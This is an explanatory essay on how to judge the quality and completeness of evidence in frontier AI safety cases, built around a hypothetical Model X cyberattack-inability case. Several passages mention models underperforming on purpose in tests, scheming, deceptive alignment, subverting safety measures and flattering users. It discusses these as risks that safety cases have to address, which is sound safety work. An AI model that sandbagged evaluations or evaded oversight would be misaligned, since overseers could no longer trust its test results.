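# Missing criteria for the quality and completeness of evidence in AI safety cases

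## What a safety case is and which criteria are missing

A safety case is a structured argument that uses evidence to show that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Companies write safety cases for nuclear plants, railways, aircraft and petrochemical sites, where a failure can kill people. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal start of the practice to the UK nuclear industry in 1965. Until then, assurance in energy and transport had mostly meant following fixed rules for product design. Accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s turned opinion against that approach, because a company could obey the rules without thoroughly examining whether its own plant was safe. With a safety case, the reviewer presumes that the system is unsafe until the developer gives convincing reasons to think otherwise.

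Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which develop frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time), both refer to safety cases in their safety policies. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) began a research programme on them in 2024. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a safety case from a collection of test scores or a checklist of good practices, because the developer also has to explain why the scores and practices give enough reason to believe that the risk is acceptable. There is no agreed way to tell when that explanation is good enough.

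### Who writes a safety case, and for what decision

Usually the developer writes the case and a reviewer inside or outside the company examines it. A decision-maker, such as a board of directors or a regulator, then uses it to decide whether to build, release, buy or license the system. *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?* (Buhl, Hilton and colleagues) describes a version for AI companies in which the reviewer is a "red team", a group whose job is to find faults. Both the red team and the decision-maker can reject the case and send it back to the writer with comments.

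Outside review matters because developers have a stake in how their own products are judged, and because people building a case tend to notice what supports it (*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, 2026). Customers need safety cases too. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a fictional robotics company that wants an AI coding agent to write software for robots that share a workspace with people. The company could build its own safety case more easily if it had one for the AI model inside the agent, but frontier developers do not currently supply them.

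Every safety case needs a scope, which fixes the system, the setting and the period that the argument covers. Google DeepMind left the scope vague when it published a case that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the ability to cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend). *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* reports that reviewers could not tell whether "the model" meant the language model alone or the model with its tools and memory, or whether "internal deployment" meant a few teams or all of Google, with its roughly 185,000 employees. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" in the case either, so the reviewers supplied their own definition: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. They also could not tell whether the case had informed a release decision or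 was only research.

The period a safety case should cover is also disputed. Safety engineers treat a safety case as a document that grows with the system from early design to retirement. Feakins and colleagues object that most safety case work on frontier AI covers only the moment of release, when the developer tests a finished model and reports that it found nothing wrong. They point out that aircraft engineers base their case on decisions they made throughout a plane's design, not merely on the fact that it did not crash in testing.

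### Claims, arguments and evidence

Safety engineers often lay out a case in a notation called Claims, Arguments, Evidence, or CAE. A claim is a statement about the system or its surroundings that is either true or false. Evidence is a record of something that people observed or worked out, such as a test result, a mathematical analysis or an expert's judgement. An argument is the reasoning that links evidence and smaller claims to a larger claim. On paper the whole thing looks like an upside-down tree, with one top claim at the head, smaller and more specific claims below it, and evidence at the ends of the branches. (A rival notation, Goal Structuring Notation, has a similar shape but calls the claims "goals" and the evidence "solutions". Its users often apply the word "argument" to the entire tree.)

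The links between claims come in a few standard types. A decomposition splits a broad claim into parts. For example, an AI system poses no unacceptable cyber risk if it poses none through each known kind of attack. A substitution replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about something similar that is easier to check, such as performance on a set of exercises. The decomposition works only if the list of attacks is complete, and the substitution works only if the exercises resemble what they stand in for. CAE users state each condition as a separate "side-claim", which needs its own evidence.

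### The Model X example

Suppose a developer wants to offer an AI model, Model X, to customers over the internet. The developer claims that Model X cannot carry out a serious cyberattack on its own. To support the claim, its engineers gave the model 300 test tasks, and it solved none of them. Each task required Model X to break into a practice computer system and retrieve a hidden string of characters as proof, an exercise known as "capture the flag".

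This is an inability argument, in which a system is argued to be safe because it lacks the capability to cause the harm in question. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) also uses an inability argument in its example safety case on cyberattacks, because this type is the simplest and best understood. The alternatives are to argue that safeguards would stop a capable system from causing harm (control) or that a capable system would reliably behave well (trustworthiness). Buhl and colleagues expect inability arguments to lose their central place as systems gain more dangerous capabilities.

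The template by Goemans and colleagues runs from the overall objective to "risk models", each of which names an attacker, a method and a target. From there it runs to proxy tasks, which stand in for the dangerous skill, and finally to the test itself. Their attackers are people who get help from an AI system, whereas Model X would act alone. Cut down to its essentials, the Model X case looks like this:

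| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Scope | The tested version of Model X, with the tools that customers will have, for one year after release |
| Top claim | Model X cannot carry out a serious cyberattack on its own |
| Side-claim about the tasks | Any model that can carry out such an attack can solve at least one of the 300 tasks |
| Middle claim | Model X cannot solve any of the 300 tasks |
| Side-claim about the test | If Model X could solve any of the tasks, it would have solved at least one in the test |
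| Bottom claim | Model X solved none of the 300 tasks in the test |
| Evidence | The task files, the logs of the model's attempts and the score sheet |

The argument runs from the bottom up, starting with the logs and the score sheet, which show what Model X did. The side-claim about the test is needed to infer what the model can do from what it did, and the side-claim about the tasks is needed to apply the result from practice systems to real attacks. Nearly everything worth disputing is in these two side-claims, yet a company announcement might contain only the top claim and the score.

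### Valid arguments and sound ones

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* defines a deductive argument as valid if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false. The argument is sound if it is valid and all its premises are actually true.

The Model X argument is valid because the top claim must be true if the bottom claim and both side-claims are true. Without the side-claim about the tasks, the argument would be invalid, because a model could fail all 300 exercises and still know another way into a power company's network. Including the side-claim makes the argument valid but doesn't show that the side-claim is true, so the argument may still be unsound.

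Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, want the steps of a safety case to be deductive wherever possible, so that "doubts have nowhere to hide". A reviewer who doubts the conclusion must then doubt a particular premise, which they can examine. Bloomfield and Rushby do not expect certainty, because the premises of a safety case are at best reasonable or plausible, and so is its conclusion. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, rely less on deduction for AI, whose behaviour people discover by testing after training. They want developers to combine deduction with statistical inference, comparison with similar systems and other forms of reasoning, and to state which form each claim relies on. For Model X the difference is smaller than it sounds, because a reviewer has to ask for grounds for the step from exercises to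 real attacks whether the developer calls it a generalisation or writes it out as a premise.

A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in the argument. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish two types. An undercutting defeater weakens the support for a claim without showing that the claim is false. For example, a reviewer might discover that the engineers tested Model X without the web browser that customers will have. A rebutting defeater is evidence against the claim itself, such as a log of Model X breaking into a real company's server. Neither example would affect the bottom claim, since the model did score zero.

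### Questions that no agreed rule answers

A score of zero could mean that the model is weak or that the test is broken. The scoring program might have rejected correct answers, or the practice systems might have crashed before Model X could reach them. Goemans and colleagues suggest independent reviews and secondary analyses to rule out such errors, but they do not say how many of the 300 logs someone has to read. Lee and colleagues found that quality criteria for evidence are stated inconsistently across the 112 studies they surveyed.

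A flawless test can still measure the wrong thing. A capture-the-flag exercise has a clear end and only one hidden string to find, while an intruder in a hospital's network may have to choose a target and deal with defenders who react. Goemans and colleagues propose that developers justify their choice of tasks with expert opinion or with experiments on people of known skill. They also warn that evaluators may have a commercial motive to pick tasks that the model does badly on. It remains a matter of judgement how closely the tasks must resemble an attack for the method to fit the claim.

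People outside the company may also be unable to check the evidence. The developer of Model X might keep its test tasks secret so that later models do not learn the answers in training, and outsiders would then have to trust the score it reports. Buhl and colleagues recommend that reviewers verify selected evidence, for instance by repeating some of the capability tests. There is no common rule for which tests reviewers should repeat or what the developer must give them.

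A true and checkable result may also support the claim only weakly. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate this with a nuclear-style safety case in which a tester reports that a system "passed N tests". An unreliable system will also pass N tests eventually if the tester ignores the failures. The report becomes informative once it states that the system met N demands in a row without a failure, and that no other failures occurred. Evidence has to distinguish a claim from its opposite. With Model X, the reviewer needs to know how likely it is that a dangerous model would also have scored zero, perhaps because the engineers gave it too little time or because it underperformed on purpose. There is no agreed threshold for how low that likelihood must be.

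These doubts all concern the quality of the developer's evidence. Completeness is a separate matter, and a case can have one without the other. Suppose the 300 tasks are realistic, correctly scored and open to inspection, but none of them involves tricking an employee into revealing a password. The evidence is good, but the case is incomplete. If the developer had instead run careless tests of every known method of attack, the case would be complete but its evidence would be poor.

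Under *Assurance 2.0*, as *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes it, a safety case is incomplete until its authors or reviewers have either refuted each potential defeater or accepted it as a remaining doubt. This criterion covers only the defeaters that someone has identified, so it would miss an unknown method of attack. Goemans and colleagues leave open whether a developer can ever know that it has identified all the relevant risk models, and how many test set-ups are enough. They call this kind of uncertainty perhaps the core challenge for frontier AI safety cases.

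Reviewers can therefore use the structure of a safety case to check that each claim has support and that each step follows, but they have no agreed standard for how good the support must be or when the search for omissions may stop. In 2024, Buhl and colleagues listed setting such a standard among the unsolved problems and expected experts to disagree more as systems advanced. In 2026, Lee and colleagues still described the construction of AI safety cases as being at a formative stage. Other safety-critical industries can use established regulations and standards to work out what a particular system must achieve, but Feakins and colleagues note that frontier AI has no equivalent. A tidy structure may also be a weaker sign of quality than it used to be, since Barrett and colleagues warn that AI tools can now produce documents that look coherent even though no person understands the system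 behind them. Two competent reviewers could agree on every line of the Model X table and still disagree on whether to approve the release, with no shared rule to settle which is right.

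## Why no method is prescribed for building the argument

Part of the gap is deliberate. In the industries where safety cases began, the regulator sets a goal, such as a limit on the risk of a fatal accident. The developer chooses how to meet it and has to defend that choice. This approach, called goal-based regulation, replaced fixed rules under which a developer only had to show compliance.

### Goal-setting in British industry

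*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces the move to safety cases back to a 1957 fire at the Windscale nuclear site, which led the British nuclear industry to adopt them eight years later. Offshore oil and gas producers followed after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, and the construction industry adopted them for high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017. The reasoning was that the people who build and run a dangerous plant are best placed to decide how to make it safe, and that a regulator's rules would lag behind a fast-changing industry.

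British operators in nuclear power, petrochemicals and rail still need the regulator to approve their safety case before they can get a licence to build or operate. The nuclear regulator comments on early drafts and publishes its Safety Assessment Principles, which *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli et al., 2024) recommends as a model for AI. A nuclear engineer can therefore choose a method knowing what the inspector will look for. Frontier AI developers can also choose their method, but they have no comparable guidance.

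The evidence that safety cases work is limited, given how widely they are used. According to Habli and colleagues, industries adopted them because they seemed sensible, without conclusive evidence of their value. They can also become mere paperwork, a danger that a review highlighted after the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006.

### Fixed rules compared with safety cases

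Buhl and colleagues compare fixed rules with safety cases as ways to regulate frontier AI. They draw on research about other industries, since no regulator had tried both approaches on AI companies. A fixed rule for Model X might require the developer to run 300 listed tasks and withhold any model that solves more than five, and an official could check compliance in an afternoon.

Safety cases are more flexible than prescribed tests. A regulator may not know which tests are adequate, and rules are slow to change. If attackers began using AI in a way that none of the 300 tasks covered, a dangerous model could pass until the regulator updated the list. Developers would also have little reason to invent a better test. A safety case makes the developer responsible for finding an adequate method, and the developer usually has more information, money and expertise than the regulator.

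Rules lead to more consistent decisions than safety cases do. Two officials who apply the same rule to Model X should reach the same verdict, while two reviewers of a safety case have to use their judgement and may disagree. A company that faces a clear rule also knows what it must do, and normally pays less to do it. Outsiders can read the rule too, but a safety case may be long, technical and partly secret, which makes it hard for them to tell whether the regulator was too lenient. Buhl and colleagues suggest that regulators could publish guidance on how they review cases, explain individual decisions or submit to audits.

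Companies could game either system. Under rules, a company might keep Model X just below the limit on the listed tasks while the model improves at everything else. Under safety cases, it might get a weak but persuasive case past the reviewer. It is equally unclear which system is more vulnerable to regulatory capture, in which an industry gains undue influence over its regulator. Lobbyists can target the drafting of rules, but case-by-case judgement leaves more room for favours, and regulators who never have to specify good practice may come to depend on the companies for expertise. Rules take regulators more work to write and update, while safety cases take more work to review.

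Buhl and colleagues conclude that conditions in frontier AI favour safety cases. Adequate rules are hard to specify, and the companies hold most of the expertise. There are also few developers, most of them well funded, so they can afford to produce safety cases and the regulator would have few to read. This last reason would weaken if many more companies built such models. Buhl and colleagues do not want regulators to rely on safety cases alone. They propose fixed rules for better-understood risks, and suggest that regulators turn practices that worked in early cases into rules for later models of similar capability.

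### Why AI is hard to write rules for

A regulator who lists the tests before a model is trained has to guess which abilities will appear, because AI developers train a model on a simple objective, such as predicting the next word, and find out afterwards what it can do. Aircraft engineers, by contrast, design control software to a specification and can trace its functions back to requirements. Lee and colleagues add that a model's behaviour depends heavily on its prompts, its tools and how people use it. Tests that suit a model in a chat window may not suit the same model once it can browse the web and run code.

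There is often no correct answer to measure safety against. Lee and colleagues describe a government pilot in which GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, replaced one of the two people who score bids for public contracts. No bid has a true score, so the researchers compared the new process with the old one. In a trial with 200 invented bids, reviews by a human and the AI were inconsistent 2.8% of the time, compared with 3.0% for two humans. The researchers had set a tolerance of 5%.

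The result supports the claim that the new process is about as consistent as the old one, but two reviewers can agree about a bid and both be wrong. The tolerance was also a choice, and if it applies to the gap between the two processes, a human and an AI whose reviews were inconsistent 8% of the time would have passed too. A regulator who prescribed this kind of comparison would still have to decide what to compare the system with and how much worse it may be.

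AI systems also keep changing. Aircraft makers freeze their software after certification, while AI companies retrain their models, refresh the data and add tools. A business that builds on another company's model may not hear of an update. Any of these changes can make old test results irrelevant. Yet Lee and colleagues found that at most a tenth of the studies they surveyed linked safety claims to monitoring after release.

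Experts disagree about how much assurance the existing techniques give, so a regulator who prescribed one would be taking a side. In 2024, AISI reported that researchers disagreed about whether capable models would try to subvert safety measures, whether people helped by other AI models could supervise systems with superhuman abilities, and whether formal proofs of safety were practical.

AISI was also "not sure how much structure is appropriate" for AI safety cases. It saw some use in formal notations such as Claims, Arguments, Evidence, because they give people a standard way to write down an incomplete argument or combine a structured outline with ordinary prose. But it expected most of the crucial details to rest on scientific debate about experiments and their results, however the argument was laid out.

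All these difficulties count against safety cases as well as fixed rules. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, treat it as an open question when a safety case is a suitable way to justify a release. Engineers developed safety cases for mature technical systems. Citing the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, Ziosi and colleagues write that a safety case is less valuable when risks are numerous, ill-defined or hard to model. No safety case can rule out unknown risks, and a well-presented one may create false confidence. Buhl and colleagues asked only whether safety cases suit frontier AI better than rules do. A regulator could agree with them and still find that no available safety case is strong enough to justify a particular release.

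### What the voluntary templates settle

In the meantime, researchers have published templates that developers may use if they wish. They differ in how much they settle:

| Template | What it settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Clymer and colleagues | Four types of argument, each with a standard list of claims, and six steps for putting a full case together | The acceptable probability of a catastrophe and the mix of arguments |
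| Goemans and colleagues | The chain from attackers to test tasks to results, for cyber risk only | The acceptable level of risk, the choice of tasks and the number of test set-ups |
| Lee and colleagues | Types of claim, argument and evidence, with four patterns for recurring problems | The thresholds and the amount of evidence |
| Habli and colleagues | The links between the ethics of using a system, the safety of the whole system and the safety of the AI model | Most of the detail for general-purpose models |

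Clymer and colleagues' four types of argument are inability, control, trustworthiness and deference. In a deference argument, people accept that a system is safe because a credible AI adviser has told them so. Each type requires the developer to support certain claims. For a trustworthiness argument, the developer has to show that it tested the system reliably in a wide variety of circumstances, and that the system will continue to behave well after release. The second claim is difficult to support because a rare input might trigger bad behaviour that never appeared in testing.

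Clymer and colleagues rate sixteen example arguments on how practical they are, how strong they could be and how well they would scale to more powerful systems. None gets the highest rating on all three. Their paper gives 0.1% as an example of an acceptable probability of catastrophe. Developers can choose whether to assign a probability to each claim and combine these into an overall estimate.

Goemans and colleagues are more specific because they cover only one kind of harm. They state their limit in words, "no unacceptable cyber risk", because they argue that a number would suggest more rigour than current methods allow. They leave others to decide how much risk is acceptable, since that also depends on the system's benefits. A developer could therefore follow the whole template and still not know whether the result is good enough.

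The template by Lee and colleagues covers more situations but is often closer to a list of things to declare. After an update, for example, the developer has to show that the new version does not score significantly worse than the old one on safety tests, and that live safety measurements stay within limits the developer declared in advance. But a small test may find no statistically significant decline even when there is one, so developers could satisfy the wording with a poor test unless someone also set a minimum test size.

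Habli and colleagues at the University of York start from the setting in which people will use the system. Their case has an ethical argument at the top, about who benefits and who bears the risk, followed by an argument about the whole system and then one about each AI model. Their example is an AI system that recommends treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The system proposed sudden large changes in the dose of a blood-pressure drug in 35% of cases, whereas clinicians had made such changes in 3%. The researchers altered the training to penalise these jumps, and the system's rate fell to 8%.

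Here a reviewer can trace a known danger to a measurement and then to a design change, although someone still has to decide whether 8% is low enough. The York template gives much less detail on general-purpose models. For these, Habli and colleagues adapt the four types of argument from Clymer and colleagues, and warn that such patterns have not yet had independent scrutiny.

No outside body requires developers to use any of these templates. Ziosi and colleagues reported in February 2026 that Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's policies applied safety cases only to particular risks. Their paper lists governments among those who recommend safety cases but names none that requires them. However, the EU's code of practice asks developers to state their reasons for a release.

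### The dispute between safety engineers and alignment researchers

Much of the work on frontier AI safety cases comes from alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering and law, accuse them of using the term "safety case" without following the methods behind it. Alignment researchers often justify safety cases by pointing to industries such as nuclear power and aviation, but Feakins and colleagues argue that this justification fails if the researchers leave out what engineers in those industries do.

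One thing Feakins and colleagues find missing is a proper hazard analysis, the systematic search for sources of harm. Engineers list the hazards and estimate how likely and how severe the resulting harm would be. They then try to remove each hazard or, where they cannot, reduce the risk. Someone has to accept responsibility for the risk that remains. The safety case explains and defends this work. Feakins and colleagues say alignment researchers concentrate on catastrophes and dangerous capabilities without saying clearly what counts as a hazard. For instance, engineers already recognise the danger of training a system towards the wrong goal, but it is unclear whether this counts as a hazard only when it could cause billions of dollars of damage.

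They also find the development stage missing, and want developers to include decisions about training data and model design. To show how, they sketch a case whose top claim is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. Under this claim, they consider the dangers of deceptive alignment (a model that merely appears to share its developers' goals) and of help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each danger, they look for controls during development, at release and afterwards.

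They also work through the reduction of weapons risk step by step. A model learns about weapons from its training data, which is too vast for developers to remove the danger completely. The developer therefore uses human feedback to train the model towards acceptable answers. Because this is imperfect, the developer adds deliberative alignment, which trains the model to reason about safety rules before it answers. Human feedback can also make a model more likely to flatter its users, and a named "risk owner" has to decide whether to accept this side effect.

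Alignment researchers can point out that their work includes some hazard analysis. Clymer and colleagues modelled their six steps partly on Failure Modes and Effects Analysis, a standard method for working out how a system's parts could fail and with what effects. Goemans and colleagues mention the same technique as a possible source for the list of risks, although they leave most hazard analysis outside their template. Feakins and colleagues themselves accept that the "threat models" of AI researchers resemble the hazardous events of safety engineering.

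Buhl and colleagues also describe a safety case that starts during development. The developer sketches the argument early, uses it to choose safeguards and keeps records as training proceeds. After release, it checks whether the safeguards perform as well as predicted in the case. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge this passage but consider it too brief. Their criticism is fair, because the detailed cyber template deals with the decision to release a finished model.

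A more basic reply is that AI developers often cannot predict what a design choice will do, whereas an aircraft designer can calculate how a thicker part will behave under load. Ziosi and colleagues report early evidence that filtering the training data can keep a model from learning complex scientific subjects but does not reliably prevent simpler tendencies such as toxic language. If so, records from development could be strong evidence that a model lacks weapons knowledge but weak evidence about other dangers, so developers would have to rely more on tests of the finished model for those.

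The engineers' own example also has a gap they would need to close, because Feakins and colleagues name controls for each stage but do not say how well the controls must work. They call setting such requirements one of the most significant challenges for advanced AI, and they expect many quantitative methods from safety engineering to struggle with it. Their criticism of the existing templates is therefore more convincing than any suggestion that the older methods could simply replace the templates.

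The two sides also disagree about fixed standards. Clymer and colleagues want regulators to begin with guidelines and turn them into hard standards where they can. They give the example of aviation, where a navigation system must locate the aircraft to within 10 nautical miles with a specified reliability. Feakins and colleagues object that safety cases exist to avoid such rigid rules, yet they also want an AI equivalent of the car industry's integrity levels, which are graded targets for reducing risk. The two positions are compatible if the regulator sets the target and lets the developer decide how to reach it.

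Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objects to writing safety cases because he thinks that having to argue that a model is safe would distort researchers' thinking. He would rather they concentrated on collecting evidence about the risks. For example, an engineer whose job is to support the claim that Model X cannot carry out a serious cyberattack might dismiss a near success in the logs as a fluke, while one told to estimate the danger would have more reason to investigate it.

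Feakins and colleagues read this as a criticism of badly made safety cases. In their tradition, engineers collect evidence about risk throughout development, and the safety case brings it together. But that reply holds only if engineers can keep the evidence separate from the conclusion their employer wants, which is difficult when the company has already chosen a release date. Buhl and colleagues see a benefit in writing the case, because they expect people who have to spell out their reasoning to notice gaps they would otherwise miss. Neither side measures how these effects balance out among AI researchers.

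To counter the one-sidedness of safety cases, Clymer and colleagues propose that outside experts write a "risk case" against the system and that the regulator consider it alongside the safety case, as in a trial. Feakins and colleagues reply that the UK Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases, not accompany them. This history is a reason for caution, but it does not show that a paid critic would fail to find errors in an AI company's argument.

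### Whether to prescribe methods now

The main argument for prescribing methods is that companies currently choose both the test and the pass mark. Ziosi and colleagues found that some developers treat a dangerous capability as a reason to stop, while others treat it as a reason to strengthen safeguards. Many also leave out a safety margin for errors in their tests. Customers and officials then struggle to compare companies' decisions. In American aviation, by contrast, the Federal Aviation Administration sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents.

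The argument against prescribing a method is that a regulator could easily choose the wrong one and then find it hard to withdraw. Companies would build their testing around it, and a model that passed might look safer than it was. Buhl and colleagues also expect the field to learn what works by writing safety cases. They therefore advise developers to start writing them now but warn decision-makers not to rely on the results until the methods are more robust. But companies keep releasing models in the meantime, and someone has to decide whether each one is safe enough.

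A regulator could avoid part of this dilemma by prescribing the questions and leaving the method open. Lee and colleagues already ask developers to state their thresholds, their criteria for evidence and the changes that would require new checks. The developer of Model X, for example, would have to say before testing how many solved tasks would count against release. It would also have to explain why the tasks resemble real attacks, but it could drop the 300 tasks if it found a better method. This would make safety cases easier to compare, though the regulator would still need criteria for judging the answers.

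## Criteria proposed for each piece of evidence

Researchers have proposed several criteria for judging evidence. Lee and colleagues, most of whom work at the Australian science agency CSIRO, concluded from the survey behind their template that many published safety cases leave out the information a reviewer would need to apply these criteria.

### The survey of 112 studies

Lee and colleagues found 1,235 papers by searching four digital libraries and another 807 by following citations from nine known papers on AI safety cases. After they removed duplicates and papers outside their scope, 77 were left. They then followed the references in the 41 that had come from the libraries and added 46 more papers. At least two of the researchers independently checked the decisions at each step.

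Next they scored the 123 papers from 1 to 5 on eleven questions, including how well each paper explained its method and how good its journal or conference was. They dropped the 11 papers that averaged below 2, and the remaining 112 had a mean score of 3.37. These scores measure the quality of the papers, not of the evidence in them, so a paper that described a template clearly could score well even if it reported no tests.

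The survey found three recurring shortcomings. Authors often claim that a system is no worse than some baseline without saying whether anyone has shown the baseline to be safe, or how much worse would be too much. Few connect their claims to monitoring after release. Many also cite tests, audits and red-team attacks without stating who was independent of whom, which conditions the work covered, how recent it was, whether others could reproduce it or which records it came from. Without these details, a reviewer cannot judge the results.

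Lee and colleagues do not say how many studies lacked each piece of information, so "many" could mean a third or nearly all. They stopped collecting papers in August 2025, when the number of publications was rising sharply. They also inferred categories for some studies that did not state them, and they warn that this could introduce bias. For arguments that a system is safe because it complies with standards, inferred cases outnumber explicit ones by about two to one. Some of the 112 studies are not about AI, and a few are literature reviews, although the selection rules excluded reviews. The survey is therefore good evidence that the gap exists in published research, but weak evidence of its size, and it provides little information about the files that AI companies do not publish.

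### How to check each criterion

Lee and colleagues name their criteria but do not define them. Reviewers can take some of the missing detail from law, software engineering and the security industry.

Evidence is relevant if it bears on the claim that the developer uses it to support. *Ethical Assurance* (2021) borrows this idea from the courts, along with two others. Evidence is material if it could affect the outcome, and admissible if no separate rule excludes it. A reviewer can check the first two by imagining the opposite result and asking whether anyone would then think differently about the claim. If the developer of Model X included its score on a school history exam, a better or worse score would change nobody's mind about cyberattacks. (Whether the 300 tasks measure the right skill is a harder question about the test method.)

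A reviewer can check a tester's independence by asking who paid for the test, who chose the tasks and who could have blocked an unwelcome result. Pieces of evidence should also be independent of one another. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which concerns AI systems with physical bodies, advises against pooling evidence without considering whether a common cause could make all of it fail. If the developer of Model X ran a second set of tasks with the same faulty scoring program, two scores of zero would hardly be more convincing than one.

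Coverage is the share of relevant conditions that a test included. A reviewer can list the tools, programming languages and types of target that matter for Model X, then mark the ones that appear in the tasks. High coverage is reassuring only if the list is good. Mazen Mohamad, a software engineering researcher, and three colleagues interviewed staff at six companies for *Managing Security Evidence in Safety-Critical Organizations* (2024). One company measured coverage against a list of threats drawn from regulations.

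Recency depends on the tested model and its configuration as well as the date of the test. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that evaluate AI, distinguishes between the age of the tested model, its tier, and gaps in the description of its configuration. A week-old test could be out of date if the testers used a cheaper version of the model or switched off its reasoning mode. A reviewer should therefore compare the tested model, its settings and its tools with those that customers will get.

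Traceability lets a reviewer follow any number in the safety case back to the raw records. For Model X, the reviewer could choose ten lines from the score sheet and ask for the log behind each one. Staff at all six companies in the interview study considered traceability essential, though their practice varied.

The raw records also have to be genuine and unaltered. In *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, Zhao proposes a machine-readable record with six parts: a label for the safety property, a description, the metric, the value, the context and the evidence. In one example, an image classifier scores 0.85 for accuracy under attack. The evidence part contains the storage address of the test log and a hash of the model, which is a string of characters that changes if anyone alters the file.

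The hash ties the score to one exact model, but the address doesn't protect the log from alteration. The developer would also need to hash the log and give that hash to an outsider. Even then, nobody could tell from the hash whether the developer had run the test ten times and kept only the most favorable result.

### The evidence part of the CSIRO template

Lee and colleagues sort evidence into seven families and give a "quality focus" for all of them except studies of a model's internals. For test results, the writer has to address how representative the data are, whether others could reproduce the procedure and which operating conditions the tests covered. A general list for all evidence adds independence and recency. The template sets no minimum for any of these, so a writer could follow it while declaring that the tester was an employee and that the results were a year old.

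Even its creators did not apply it fully in their example about public contracts. The example follows a pattern whose evidence includes an independent audit of the experiment, but they list only a dataset, a statistical report, expert summaries, the test protocol and the scripts. They also identify the model only as GPT-4o, without a version.

Each criterion is harder to meet for some families of evidence than for others. Automated tests are easy to trace because a computer can log every step, but they can't easily cover the many ways people might use a general-purpose model. Comparisons with people or older systems also need a fair comparator that faced the same tasks. The main difficulty with numerical risk models is justifying the assumptions and checking them against real data.

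Lee and colleagues treat red-teaming as a form of testing, but red teams improvise, so no fixed list of conditions shows what they covered. AISI argues that a team's failure to break a safety measure counts as evidence only if there is good reason to think the team was capable and had an incentive to succeed. The developer should therefore record the attackers' skills, hours worked, access to the system and any reward for success. Even a skilled team may not be very independent if it relies on the developer for its next contract.

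Expert judgement is difficult to trace because much of the reasoning is unstated. Ten experts may have formed their opinions from the same two papers, in which case their agreement adds little evidence. Lee and colleagues ask for varied expertise, transparent reasoning and an explicit statement of uncertainty. If each expert writes down an estimate before the group discussion, a reviewer can more easily check whether the experts influenced one another.

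The identity of the tester matters less for a formal proof, since anyone with the right software can check the steps. Relevance is harder to establish, because a proof applies to a mathematical description of a system, and the real system may differ from it. Suppose engineers prove that the software around Model X blocks all network access. Their proof would not cover a connection that they left out of the description, and a software update could make the proof obsolete.

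Field data come from real use, so they are often more relevant than laboratory tests. But they are unavailable when a developer first decides whether to release a model, and they cover only the incidents that someone noticed. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) distinguishes evidence about behaviour from evidence about operation. A robot's completion of a physical task is evidence about its behaviour, and it is also evidence about operation only if the researchers evaluated a process such as monitoring, maintenance or updating.

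Studies of a model's internals try to explain its behaviour from the calculations inside it. Lee and colleagues found only six studies that explicitly used such evidence, compared with about 40 that used tests. Relevance is the main obstacle, because researchers have to show that an internal pattern corresponds to something like an intention to deceive. AISI expects these methods to need support from a red team or from other evidence that they are accurate.

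### Evidence about the evidence

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) splits the use of a report as evidence into two claims, that the report purports to show something and that it is trustworthy. Trustworthiness can include relevance and traceability. But the evidence for trustworthiness must also be trustworthy, so the argument could become "horribly recursive". Where the same people and procedures produced much of the evidence, a single argument for trustworthiness across the whole safety case can partly address this problem.

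Mohamad's CASCADE method does something similar for security assurance cases, which resemble safety cases but argue that a system is secure against attackers. Wherever evidence supports a claim, the writer adds a second claim, which *Towards Understanding and Applying Security Assurance Cases for Automotive Systems* (2024) words as "The evidence provided for claim X achieves an acceptable level of confidence." This prevents the writer from taking the quality of the evidence for granted, but somebody still has to decide what level is acceptable.

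Security specialists have not solved the problem either. *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* (Mohamad, 2023) reports that only a few studies deal even partly with the quality of a security case's argument and evidence. In *Security Assurance Cases* (2020), Mohamad and two colleagues reviewed 51 studies, of which 36 included some validation of their proposals. In 31 of those 36, the researchers validated their own proposals, and third parties did the validation in only five.

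Practice inside companies was also incomplete. In the interview study, staff described ways to assess existing evidence, such as auditing suppliers and measuring test coverage, but said little about how to produce good evidence. Some suggested recording their confidence in the people who produced it. Scattered evidence is hard to check, but a central store is an attractive target for attackers. An AI company with logs of hacking tests would face the same trade-off.

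The car industry's cybersecurity standard, ISO/SAE 21434, calls for security cases. A rule requiring AI developers to write a safety case would therefore not by itself make them show that their evidence is good.

### Attempts to grade evidence

Medicine has frameworks for rating how much confidence to place in a body of trials, but the closest equivalents for AI grade something narrower. *Towards Safe World Models*, which covers systems that learn to predict how their surroundings will change, sorts published evidence into four classes by directness. E1 is evidence about the world model itself, E2 is about its interface with other components, E3 is about the wider system, and E4 is background. A careless experiment on the world model could still be E1, so a reviewer would need to grade the experiment's quality separately.

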